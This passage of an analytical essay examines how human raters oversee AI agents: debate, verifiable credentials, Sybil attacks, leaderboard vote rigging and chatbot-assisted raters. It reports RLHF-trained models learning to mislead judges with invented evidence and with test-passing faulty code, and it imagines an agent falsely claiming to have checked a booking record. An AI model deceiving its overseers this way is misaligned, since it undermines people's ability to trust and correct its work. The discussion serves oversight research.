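*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) applied a similar procedure to a set of medical calculations. An AI system reviewed each answer five times and flagged it if at least four reviews found a clinically significant error. Physicians then assessed the written criticisms in selected cases.

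The method should suit refunds, because a challenger can point to the purchase date or a clause in the policy. It suits disputes about priorities less well. If two clerks disagree about whether the agent should have offered a voucher, a challenger can provide arguments but no document that settles the matter. The expert may then choose whichever argument is more persuasive.

### Persuasive wrong answers

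Training can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this in two small models that are now far out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. Developers usually approximate this approval automatically, because asking people about every answer would be too expensive.

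One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the other wrote short programs. Before and after the training, people had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often afterwards. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

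| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People checked code by running a few simple tests, and the programming reward imitated this. After training, the model's faulty programs often passed the tests that its human judges wrote, even though it had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so people relied on tests even more. When answering questions, the model learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for the wrong answer.

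Nobody instructed the models to deceive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people much less. The judges would probably have caught more errors with more time. But the risk applies to any developer who trains an agent on human verdicts, because the agent may learn to exploit whatever the raters overlook. For example, if the airline's clerks never open the booking record, training could favour an agent that says it has checked the record when it hasn't.

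### Judging a more capable system

Judging a system is harder when it knows more than the judge. Judges can ask another AI system for help, but that help may be wrong. AI help raised experts' accuracy by about 20 percentage points in Huang and colleagues' first round of challenges. In two studies reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers with access to an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, correct. Giving them useful extra help was difficult.

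How accurately people judge depends partly on the form of help they get. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that compared a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, with two debaters who argued for opposing answers. The judges, some of them people and some AI models, were less accurate with the single adviser. When the adviser was a person, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser had obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

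*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of several supervision methods in four games. Debate, in which an opponent argues against the system, had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between supervisor and system. But every method, including debate, did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to problems in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, and experts marked the errors in most of the flawed ones. It also includes arguments that are right that a program is faulty but wrong about what the fault is. A test that recorded only the verdict would count such an argument as a success. Raters of agents should therefore have to name the step that went wrong and explain why.

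### When checking is easier than producing

A common reply to these worries is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of finding one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find it quickly, but everyone can see that "sky" works. Weaker chess players can often recognise that a grandmaster's move is good once someone has led them through it.

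People still have to check their answers. Kahneman and Klein also discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. This check takes seconds, but about half of the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

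A judge may not need to know the full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines partial verdicts from specialists, such as doctors and financial analysts, to evaluate AI systems on problems no single specialist could solve. A heart specialist, for instance, might rule out a heart condition without knowing what the patient does have.

The advantage is greatest when a judge can reject a decision by finding one fault. A clerk can reject a forbidden cancellation after reading the fare, the purchase date and the relevant clause, even if the agent's explanation is persuasive. Approving a decision is harder, because the clerk has to be satisfied that the agent didn't overlook anything. This is still manageable for most refunds, because the policy limits which facts could matter.

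A reviewer can confirm that a code change fixes the reported bug by running the program before and after the change. Confirming that the change breaks nothing else is harder, especially in a large system. The reviewer may have to work out how the rest of the code depends on the changed part, which can take as long as writing the fix.

Checking helps least when the question is whether an agent chose the best option. A scientist can verify that a research plan has a large enough sample and stays within its budget. To judge whether the plan is the best use of the year, the scientist also has to think of other good plans and estimate what each would achieve, which is most of the work of producing a plan.

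## How verified human judgement is meant to work

An airline that relies on its clerks' verdicts may have to defend them to people who don't trust the airline. Suppose it reports that five experienced clerks approved 80% of its agent's refusals. A regulator, or another airline considering buying the same agent, would have to take the first airline's word that there were five clerks, that they were experienced, and that they all used the same rubric. Ontology proposes a way for outsiders to check these claims.

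### Ontology's argument

Ontology argues that there is no standard framework for assessing agents' decisions, as opposed to their execution. It predicts that a prominent failure will expose this gap, when people trace the failure to a planning decision that no test had measured. It expects human judgement to fill the gap, with a record of who rated each decision, which version of the rubric they used, and what share of raters returned for later rounds.

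Ontology's *When benchmarks break* calls this kind of record evaluator provenance. Without it, the company argues, people can settle a dispute about a benchmark only by deciding whether to believe the publisher or the critic. Ontology's *When human oversight becomes a compliance requirement* compares such records with those in drug manufacturing, where an inspector doesn't accept a company's assurance that its batch records are fine. The records have to name qualified people, carry dates and reveal any tampering.

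Ontology thinks AI developers will soon need similar evidence, and cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. That requirement mainly concerns people who supervise a system in use, so it doesn't obviously extend to people who rate an agent in testing.

Ontology supplies an identity system and a wallet app that such records could use, but it doesn't offer a complete rating service or carry out audits. The comparison with drugs is fair, but even good batch records only show an inspector who made a drug and how, and someone still has to test whether the drug works.

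### One verdict from start to finish

Suppose Farah has handled airline refunds for six years and wants to rate AI agents' decisions. She first needs signed statements from two issuers, which are organisations that check facts about people. The first issuer confirms that she has no other account in the pool of raters. In Ontology's scheme, this issuer is a "trust framework" with published rules, separate from the company that hires the raters. The second issuer, perhaps a professional body, confirms her experience.

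Farah keeps these signed statements, called verifiable credentials, in a wallet app. They refer to her by a decentralised identifier, or DID, a string of characters that leads to a public key. Only Farah holds the matching private key. When she signs a message with it, anyone can use the public key to confirm that she signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The identifier doesn't belong to any rating company, so she keeps it when she changes companies.

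Her credential may also contain her name, date of birth and employer, which the airline's auditor doesn't need to know. Selective disclosure lets her hide them. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out a standard way to do this, known as SD-JWT or RFC 9901. It works in four steps:

1. The issuer adds a random string to each claim and computes a hash of the result. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes and that nobody can feasibly turn back into the data.
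2. The issuer signs the list of hashes and gives it to Farah, along with the readable claims and their random strings.
3. Farah passes on the signed list, but only the readable claims that the auditor needs.
4. The auditor hashes those claims and checks that the results are on the signed list.

Without the random strings, someone could work out a person's birth date by hashing all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and seeing which one matched.

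This procedure guarantees that Farah has shown exactly what the issuer signed, but not that the statement is true or that she is unique. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), from the web standards consortium W3C, states that a credential can pass verification even if its claims are false. If an issuer mistakenly certified one person twice, both credentials would pass.

Farah then reads a log that ends at the agent's decision. The agent has refused to cancel the trip of the customer whose mother is unwell. Farah records and signs her verdict. The rating platform checks her credentials and adds its own signature. The invented record below shows the result.

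| Field | Value | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | did:example:f4r4h | Which other verdicts came from the same identifier |
| Uniqueness | "Holds one account in this pool", signed by a trust framework | Who vouched for this, and under what rules |
| Qualification | "Five or more years in airline refunds", signed by a professional body | Whether the rater met the entry requirement |
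| Withheld claims | Three hashes | Nothing, unless Farah reveals the claims |
| Decision | Hash of conversation 4127, ending at the refusal | Whether the verdict belongs to this exact log |
| Rubric | Refund rubric, version 2.1 | Which criteria applied |
| Verdict | Not acceptable: the agent should have asked what the insurance covers | How the verdict counts towards the score |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42 UTC | Whether the verdict came before or after other events |
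| Signatures | Farah's and the platform's | Whether anyone has altered the record |
| Status | List 12, position 48,213 | Whether the platform has withdrawn the verdict |

Ontology's outline of a record includes the rubric, the issuer, the date, the signature and any evidence of expertise. It doesn't include the hash of the conversation, but without something like it, the airline could attach Farah's verdict to a different log.

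The last field refers to a status list, a long published string of ones and zeros in which each credential has its own position. To revoke a credential, the issuer changes its digit. An auditor downloads the whole list to check one position. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024), which defines the format, explains that the issuer therefore can't tell which of more than 100,000 entries the auditor wanted to see.

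A credential with a clear entry must still pass other checks before it is accepted. *Credential Status & Revocation*, a guide from the identity software company walt.id, treats the signature, the expiry date and trust in the issuer as separate checks. If a credential has been revoked, the auditor also needs to know the reason and the date from which the problem applies, which the digit alone doesn't show. Farah's September verdict is still sound if her professional membership lapses in December, but not if the professional body discovers in December that she never worked in refunds.

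Ontology is only partly right that these standards were settled years ago. The basic ideas are several years old, but W3C adopted version 2.0 of the credentials standard in May 2025, one of seven related specifications covered in Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. SD-JWT became a Proposed Standard that November, the first of two levels at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

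### What the records make easier

An auditor with the signed records can recompute the airline's score. Suppose five raters each judged the same 200 refusals, and the airline reports that 80% of the verdicts were approvals. The auditor checks the signatures, finds five identifiers with 200 verdicts each, and counts 800 approvals out of 1,000. A month later, the platform discovers that one rater approved everything without opening a log, and it revokes that rater's verdicts. The auditor can then remove them and correct the score to 600 out of 800, or 75%, which an outsider with only the published total could not do.

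Signatures don't show whether any records are missing. If the airline had quietly discarded 100 rejections, every remaining record would still be genuine, but the score would be 800 out of 900, or 89%. To guard against this, the airline could publish the list of raters and conversations before the rating starts, so outsiders know how many verdicts to expect.

The records also help detect drift, a gradual change in a rater's standards. The platform could mix the same 40 conversations into Farah's work every few months. If she approves 24 of them in March and 34 in September under the same version of the rubric, her standards have probably changed. Any company can do this with an ordinary database if each rater keeps the same account number. Signed records also protect against a company editing its database afterwards, and they let Farah's history continue when she changes platforms.

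Ontology's *Reputation as public infrastructure* presents this portability as a remedy for lock-in, where raters stay with a platform because leaving would mean losing their track record. A new client could also see how Farah had performed elsewhere instead of testing her from the beginning. But the client would need to know what her reputation measured. If it measured agreement with other raters, she would lose standing each time she was right and the others were wrong.

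A long track record also weakens her privacy. Anyone who can link thousands of dated verdicts to one identifier can work out her usual hours and specialism, and perhaps where she works. W3C warns that machine-readable credentials could make such correlation easier. Farah could use a separate identifier for each client, but her clients could then see a shared history only if she linked the identifiers.

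### The dispute over METR's graph

Ontology cites two disputes as evidence that benchmarks need such records. One concerns a widely cited graph from METR, which shows AI agents completing increasingly long tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

Ontology quotes a critic's phrase, "numerous severe errors", but doesn't list the errors. Witkin makes more specific criticisms in *Against the METR graph*, a 2026 article for the AI publication Transformer. The table covers whether signed records of the people METR timed would have exposed each problem.

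| Witkin's criticism | Would signed records have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Only about three people successfully completed each task | Yes, but METR had already published the totals |
| METR found these people mainly through its staff's professional contacts | Only if the records included how each person was recruited |
| METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most would not win | No |
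| They lacked background knowledge: on tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster | Partly, if credentials covered experience with the code |
| Of 35 task families Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions that models may have memorised | No |
| The tasks are tidier than real work | No |
| The error bars leave out uncertainty about the human times | Partly, because linking each time to a person would help someone estimate it |

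Witkin found most of this in METR's own papers and public code, so ordinary openness was enough to make the criticism possible. Witkin also argues that nobody could calculate proper error bars for the human completion times, partly because the same people completed several tasks. Statisticians can allow for repeated measurements if they know which times came from whom. Signed records would show that, but they would not correct for an unrepresentative group of people.

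METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main authors, answered similar criticisms in a January post for METR (2026). He accepts that individual estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Kwa also accepts that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, but he defends the long-run trend, in which horizons double every six to seven months. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in the human times should have little effect on the trend.

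Witkin disagrees because the errors may not be the same for all tasks. An expert might save hours on a long task but only seconds on a short one. In a rough calculation, horizons that double every seven months grow 10,000-fold in about 93 months. If the longest tasks really take a tenth as long as METR thinks, and the shortest are measured correctly, horizons grow only 1,000-fold in that time. Each doubling would then take 9.3 months, a third longer, but growth would still be fast. Recent changes in the trend are less certain, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

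In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake of a different kind. As METR (2026) explains, its software had added a penalty term when fitting the curves, so it had not found the best fit to the data. The error affects the results through two fitted numbers, h and β:

50% horizon = h

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 and two hours when β is 2. A mistake in fitting β would therefore give the wrong horizon even if every human time were genuine and signed.

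A record of human verdicts would clearly help in one part of METR's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a program scores the tasks, but several people review runs in which an agent may have cheated and decide whether to change the score. Signed verdicts would show who made each decision and why. They would not address the main disputes, which concern the choice of tasks, how METR found and paid the people it timed, and the statistics.

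### MLE-bench has no human raters

The other dispute, over MLE-bench, is a poor fit for Ontology's argument because that benchmark has no pool of evaluators. Ontology's *Evaluator-backed benchmarking* discusses criticism of MLE-bench, a test of how well agents build machine-learning systems, and argues that any benchmark with an opaque pool of evaluators can be gamed. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, *MLE-bench*, 2024). The agent submits a file of predictions, a program scores it, and the agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human competitors, who don't judge the agent themselves.

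The weaknesses are in the data. The public code page for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* lists several competitions whose files give away the answers. In one, the agent has to predict whether people who asked strangers online for a free pizza received one. The data include a field for the giver's username, which reveals the outcome. Removing the field or dropping the competition would fix this, and OpenAI recommends dropping it.

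OpenAI marks leaderboard entries that are known to use leaked answers, including the top one, which won medals in 77.8% of attempts. For recent entries, the mark depends on teams disclosing this themselves, so a team that says nothing can look more honest than one that admits using them. Provenance records could help only if they covered the agent's code and what it accessed during the test. Checking the identity of human raters would not help.

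### Whether people share the models' blind spots

Ontology has a stronger case when it warns against LLM judges that check one another. Its article *When the judge shares the blind spot* (2026) cites a study in which eight models made consistent mistakes on counterintuitive probability problems. In the article's example, someone rolls two dice and says that at least one shows a six, and the problem is to find the chance that both do. Many people answer one in six. But 11 of the 36 equally likely rolls contain at least one six, and only one of those is a double six, so the answer is one in 11. If two models share the faulty shortcut, their agreement on one in six is not evidence that it is right.

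The article concludes that only verifiable human judgement escapes this failure, but concedes that people take the same shortcut and that an anonymous rater who answers "one in six" is no better than the model. It proposes tracking each person's consistency over time. A person who always says "one in six" is perfectly consistent, so this works only if someone compares the answers with known results. Anyone can count dice outcomes without a human rater, but there may be no known result for an airline's hardest refund decisions.

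The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that people can be useful despite their blind spots as long as they and the models tend to fail on different cases. In the fact-checking study of PhD-level specialists, the specialists and the AI fact-checker were both wrong on 16 of the hidden claims. Unrelated mistakes would have overlapped on about 15 claims on average, so the specialists' errors in that study were nearly independent of the AI's. This may not hold for probability puzzles, where people and models tend to give the same wrong answer, or for raters who use AI to form their verdicts.

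### Proof of Judgement

Ontology's first deployment of these ideas is Proof of Judgement, a campaign that recruits video-game players to evaluate AI in games for pay. Ontology announced it on 3 August 2026 in *Evaluating AI in games needs a trust layer, not another leaderboard*. Players connect their existing gaming accounts to the company's ONTO Wallet, which shows that the accounts are active and not new. They then claim an identifier called an ONT ID, which Ontology says proves that each player is unique. The company assesses the quality of their ratings from the work itself, and players keep the resulting reputation in their wallets.

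Buyers see a ranked pool of unnamed evaluators. For each judgement, they can see which evaluator made it, that person's record at the time, and how closely the person agreed with the others. Ontology says the pool starts small and doesn't compete on volume.

Games are a sensible place to begin because there is no answer key for whether a computer-controlled companion is enjoyable over an hour of play, and players are the best authority on what they enjoy. Ontology also wants evaluators to judge whether an agent pursued its real objective or only the measured one. That is closer to judging decision quality, and hours of play are weaker evidence that someone can do it well. Success in games would also be weak evidence that the approach works for refunds, since a skilled player may know nothing about fare rules.

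In ONTO's *PALZ*, an earlier campaign run with a games company in May 2026, players verified their accounts on the gaming platform Steam to qualify for rewards. Several wallets linked to the same Steam account counted as one entry. This stopped players from entering twice with one account, but not from entering with two accounts.

Four months after the launch, there is little evidence about how well Proof of Judgement works. None of the headlines on Ontology's news page from 2 September to 4 December 2026 announces results from it. A useful report would include the number of players, how often they agreed, how many duplicate accounts the checks caught, and how players scored on hidden items with known answers.

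### Verified raters without portable credentials

Other companies already sell verified human judgement in a more conventional way. Prolific, which recruits people for research studies and AI evaluation, advertises several layers of participant checks in *Not every gap in your model needs the same kind of human*. It also advertises experts in fields such as medicine and law, whose credentials it checks against official registries. It can trace submissions to a verified participant and offers studies that follow the same people over time.

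Ontology contrasts its approach with marketplaces that vet experts once, when they join, and keep the result in their own database. "Once" doesn't describe Prolific well, because it advertises continuous fraud detection and persistent participant IDs. But Prolific's clients do rely on the company to run the checks and keep the records honestly, whereas a third party could test the signatures on portable credentials without the platform's help. That third party would still have to trust whoever issued the credentials.

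PureSapiens, a 2026 hackathon prototype described by Chainlink, relies more on cryptography. It uses World ID, a system for proving that a user is a unique human, and stores a code for each person that doesn't reveal who they are. This checks whether contributors are real people, but not whether they can understand an insurance policy.

A company like Prolific or a well-maintained internal panel may be enough for an airline that only wants to improve its own agent. Portable credentials become more useful when raters work for several companies, or when the airline has to convince an outsider who trusts neither the airline nor its supplier. In either case, the airline should test raters on refund cases with known answers before it relies on their verdicts in unclear cases.

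## What proof of a unique person does and does not secure

Testing raters on known refund cases shows how well each account performs, but one person may control several accounts. In a Sybil attack, one person or group poses as many independent participants. Suppose an airline asks a pool of 100 rater accounts whether its agent was right to refuse a difficult cancellation. Seventy honest raters split evenly, 35 to 35, and one person controls the other 30 accounts and votes yes with all of them. The refusal gets 65 approvals out of 100, which looks like a clear majority. Counting that person only once would give 36 out of 71, or about 51%.

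The extra accounts also distort quality checks. They always agree with each other, so a platform that scores raters by agreement will tend to rate them highly, and the Dawid and Skene method may give them extra weight. Ontology adds that in training data, duplicate accounts push a model towards whatever their owner wants instead of just adding random noise. It believes a significant share of paid ratings comes from such accounts, but its evidence is anecdotal and it concedes rigorous figures are scarce.

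### Rigged votes on model leaderboards

The best measurements of the harm come from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that:

chance that A beats B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the two models' scores. Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 0.2 gives a model a 55% chance of winning. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes.

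*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that simple software can recognise most models by the words they use, even when their names are hidden to stop people from voting for a favourite. With well-chosen prompts, it identified a target model more than 95% of the time. The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise abstains. Moving Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts because the model rarely came up. If the site allowed each account 100 prompts a day, this would take one account 450 days, or 450 accounts a single day. A limit on each account is therefore little use if people can easily open more accounts.

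Attackers can also gain from contests that don't include their target. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote for any third model over that rival lowers the rival's score, and the target may overtake it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. With 20,000 added votes, the method raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only for the target. The simulated attacker knew every model's name. In a smaller simulation, where software had to guess the names, the average gain was three to five places.

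Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found similar weaknesses in a public set of more than 100,000 LMArena votes. Adding fewer than 2,000 votes raised many models two or three places, and the largest gain from adding up to 10,000 was 20 places. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's total votes. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million, so the same two- or three-place rise there might take about 100,000 added votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes could also change the top places on leaderboards for vision, web design and search.

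All these attacks were simulations, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its rankings.

Proof of uniqueness would make such attacks harder. Fleisig and colleagues expect that verified log-ins would force an attacker to coordinate many people. Verified log-ins would also make suspicious voting easier to spot, because they would make it harder for an attacker to spread votes over several accounts, which Min and colleagues say can weaken checks on individual users. But the checks have other weaknesses. In one test, an attacker who voted normally about a fifth of the time cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

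*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) notes that some leaderboards verify users more strictly than others. TTS Arena, a site that compares computer-generated voices, requires voters to have an account on the AI platform Hugging Face that is at least 30 days old, according to its *Voting* page. This stops someone from creating many accounts and voting with them the same day, but not from creating them and waiting 30 days.

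Even if every voter is unique and honest, a skewed choice of prompts can change the ranking. When Fleisig and colleagues added copies of real votes on Hungarian prompts, the model Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th. Rashad describes a similar case on a leaderboard for Arabic voices in *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard*. One model won 91 of 92 contests during a surge of votes on 23 July, which looked like manipulation. A proposed filter would have dropped it from second place to fifteenth. Reviewers concluded that the votes were legitimate, because the model was especially good at the Saudi and Gulf Arabic prompts. The site kept all 6,622 votes and added separate rankings for each dialect. An airline can avoid this problem by choosing the conversations itself instead of letting raters pick them.

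### The market in annotator accounts

Paid rating work also attracts people who care only about the wages. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts for AI training work. Accounts with Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, were the most sought after, but traders also offered accounts with other platforms, including Prolific.

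Outlier pays more in rich countries, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is valuable to a worker in Kenya. The person whose name is on the account supplies an identity document and a phone number. The worker uses a residential proxy, a service that makes their internet traffic appear to come from a home in the country where the account is registered.

A trader with a Kenyan number began opening an Outlier account in the name of a reporter posing as a Spanish resident. The trader claimed to obtain ten accounts a day. The group had about 1,000 members. In a second test, a reporter offered workers 40% of an account's earnings. One applicant already had an arrangement with an account owner in Canada that paid 50%. Another, who managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 accounts.

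The investigation is good evidence that a market exists but can't show how much of the work goes through it. Most of the figures are claims by people in an illicit trade, and one seller took $100 from a reporter without handing over an account. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that Outlier catches at least some of the fraud. The company told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it monitors accounts for suspicious activity.

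Identity checks alone can't stop account renting, because the name on the account belongs to a real person who has agreed to lend it. If 40 Spaniards each rent out an account, the platform records 40 unique people, even if one worker in another country does all the rating.

### How an issuer checks that someone is new

Anyone can create as many decentralised identifiers as they like, so Farah, the refund clerk who wants to rate agents' decisions, could enrol under several. Ontology argues that selective disclosure can prove uniqueness just as it proves a rater's qualifications. This is true only if the issuer has reliably checked that the person is new.

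*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer gives an eligible person at most one credential. The limit applies separately to each issuer, so a rating pool that accepts credentials from three issuers could admit the same person three times.

Issuers can check for repeat enrolments in several ways:

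| Method | How it detects a repeat | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The issuer records a tax or identity number and refuses to accept it again | Some people have no papers, while others have passports from two countries; a government can refuse to issue papers |
| Biometrics | The issuer compares a scan of the face or iris with everyone already enrolled | Scans can match the wrong person; an attacker may fool the scanner; people can't replace a stolen iris pattern |
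| Vouching | Existing members vouch for a newcomer, and others can object | Friends can vouch for a person who doesn't exist; newcomers may not know any members |

Some systems combine methods. Proof of Humanity, for example, requires a video, a deposit and a member willing to vouch for the applicant. Other members then have several days to challenge the application, and a successful challenger takes the deposit. AI-generated video has made such checks less reliable.

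Biometric checks become harder as more people enrol, because the issuer has to compare each newcomer with everyone else. Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a billion for each comparison, and the errors are independent. For a newcomer compared with ten million people, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 1%

The issuer would therefore wrongly reject about 10,000 of the next million genuine newcomers. With a billion people enrolled, it would reject about 63% of newcomers. A pool of 10,000 raters with its own database would wrongly reject only about one newcomer in 100,000.

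The issuer could reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance before it declares a match. But then it would more often fail to recognise someone who had already enrolled, and that person would get a second credential. People the system rejects also need a way to appeal, usually by showing documents or meeting a member of staff.

### One pseudonym for each service

Once Farah has a credential, she needs to show the airline's pool that she hasn't already joined, without giving her name. Adler and colleagues propose a different pseudonym for each service. In one common design, it works like this:

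1. When Farah enrols, her wallet creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
2. When she joins the airline's pool, her wallet combines the secret with the pool's name and computes a hash of the result. This hash is her pseudonym.
3. The wallet also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the pseudonym comes from a certified secret without revealing the secret.
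4. The pool checks the proof and rejects her if it already has the same pseudonym.

If Farah tries to join again, her wallet produces the same pseudonym and the pool blocks her. The pool can also ban her permanently without knowing who she is. If she joins another company's pool, her wallet produces an unrelated pseudonym because that pool has a different name. The two companies can't link her accounts from the pseudonyms, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

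The scheme needs a way to replace lost credentials without letting people join the same pool twice. If Farah loses her phone and gets a new secret, her pseudonyms will change. She could then join a pool again unless the issuer cancels the old credential and the pool can recognise the replacement.

### Hired people on Idena

The most detailed evidence of what can happen after enrolment comes from Idena, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) launched in August 2019. It aimed to give each person one vote and an equal reward. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, describes how a small number of operators had gained control of much of the network by May 2022.

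Every one to three weeks, all members took a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, in which the right arrangement of photographs told a story and the wrong one made no sense. The shared timing made it hard for one person to pass with several accounts, although a few people may have managed two or three. Bots failed to create fake accounts during the period studied, but today's AI models would probably do much better on such puzzles.

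Idena also made accounts hard to sell. Anyone who holds an account's secret key can control the account. The network locked 20% of an account's rewards, and withdrawing this money closed the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key and withdraw the money after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Operators got round this by hiring people to take the tests while keeping the keys themselves. In 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people willing to do this for payment in local currency. An Indonesian operator later had over 1,400 paid accounts. The reward for each account varied with the price of Idena's currency and was roughly $2 to $14 a round in the later period. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that typical hourly wages were $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator could pay local rates for a short test and still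 make a profit.

In March 2021, Idena began letting accounts join pools openly, partly to make them visible. An operator could then run one computer for a whole pool instead of one for each account, which made large pools cheaper. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%, while the share outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that made transactions at the same moment or one after another, and for rewards that went to the operator and did not return to the members. In all 31 pools, they found signs that someone else had access to the members' keys. Payments between pools suggested that some had the same operator, leaving 23 separate operators. By May 2022, these 23 controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about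 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts.

The ledger is strong evidence of who controlled the accounts but doesn't show what the members understood or agreed to. Some may have knowingly paid an operator to manage an account for them. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this was uncommon, partly because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from dissatisfied customers. This lack of advertisements and complaints is weaker evidence than two large operators' admissions that they paid people to take the tests. The 40% figure may be too low, because the analysis left out 84 pools of intermediate size. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman own its currency, but the findings are unfavourable to the project.

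Idena paid people mainly for showing that they were unique and keeping an account active, whereas a rating pool pays them for work, so Idena's figures don't predict how many raters would rent out their credentials. But someone who wants an agent to score well also has a reason to pay for those credentials. Paying 30 people Idena's $14 reward would cost $420, which is little compared with the value of a good result on an influential benchmark.

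This weakens Ontology's argument that uniqueness credentials would make Sybil attacks uneconomic because an attacker couldn't create accounts faster than the issuer revoked them. Idena's operators didn't need to invent people, and an issuer can't revoke a rented credential until it discovers the rental. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites were offering World ID accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for outright sale, in one case allegedly for $30.

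### Verified people who leave the judging to a chatbot

A rater can keep control of a credential and still not do the judging. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed such answers. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

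Workers' own reports also suggest that the practice is common. Velutharambath and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that 34% of participants on Prolific reported using language models for open-ended questions. This figure counts people who admitted using a model, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that a model wrote.

Researchers have no reliable way to detect when participants use AI. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed it, the most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28. A careful participant can avoid both. Some researchers warn participants against using AI or disable copying and pasting. These measures reduce AI use but don't eliminate it, and a warning may give people the idea.

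These figures concern written answers. A rater who asks a chatbot for a verdict and then clicks "approve" leaves even less evidence. The airline would be paying for human judgement but getting an LLM judge's verdict submitted by a person. If many raters used the same chatbot, they would also repeat its mistakes. Some uses are harmless or helpful, such as finding the right clause in a long policy, so the airline should tell raters what help they may use and ask them to record it.

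Other raters don't pay attention. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models decide whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 online workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Students recruited locally cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than the online workers who described themselves as experts in English. Proof that each worker was a unique person would not have identified the careless ones.

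### Collusion and faulty issuers

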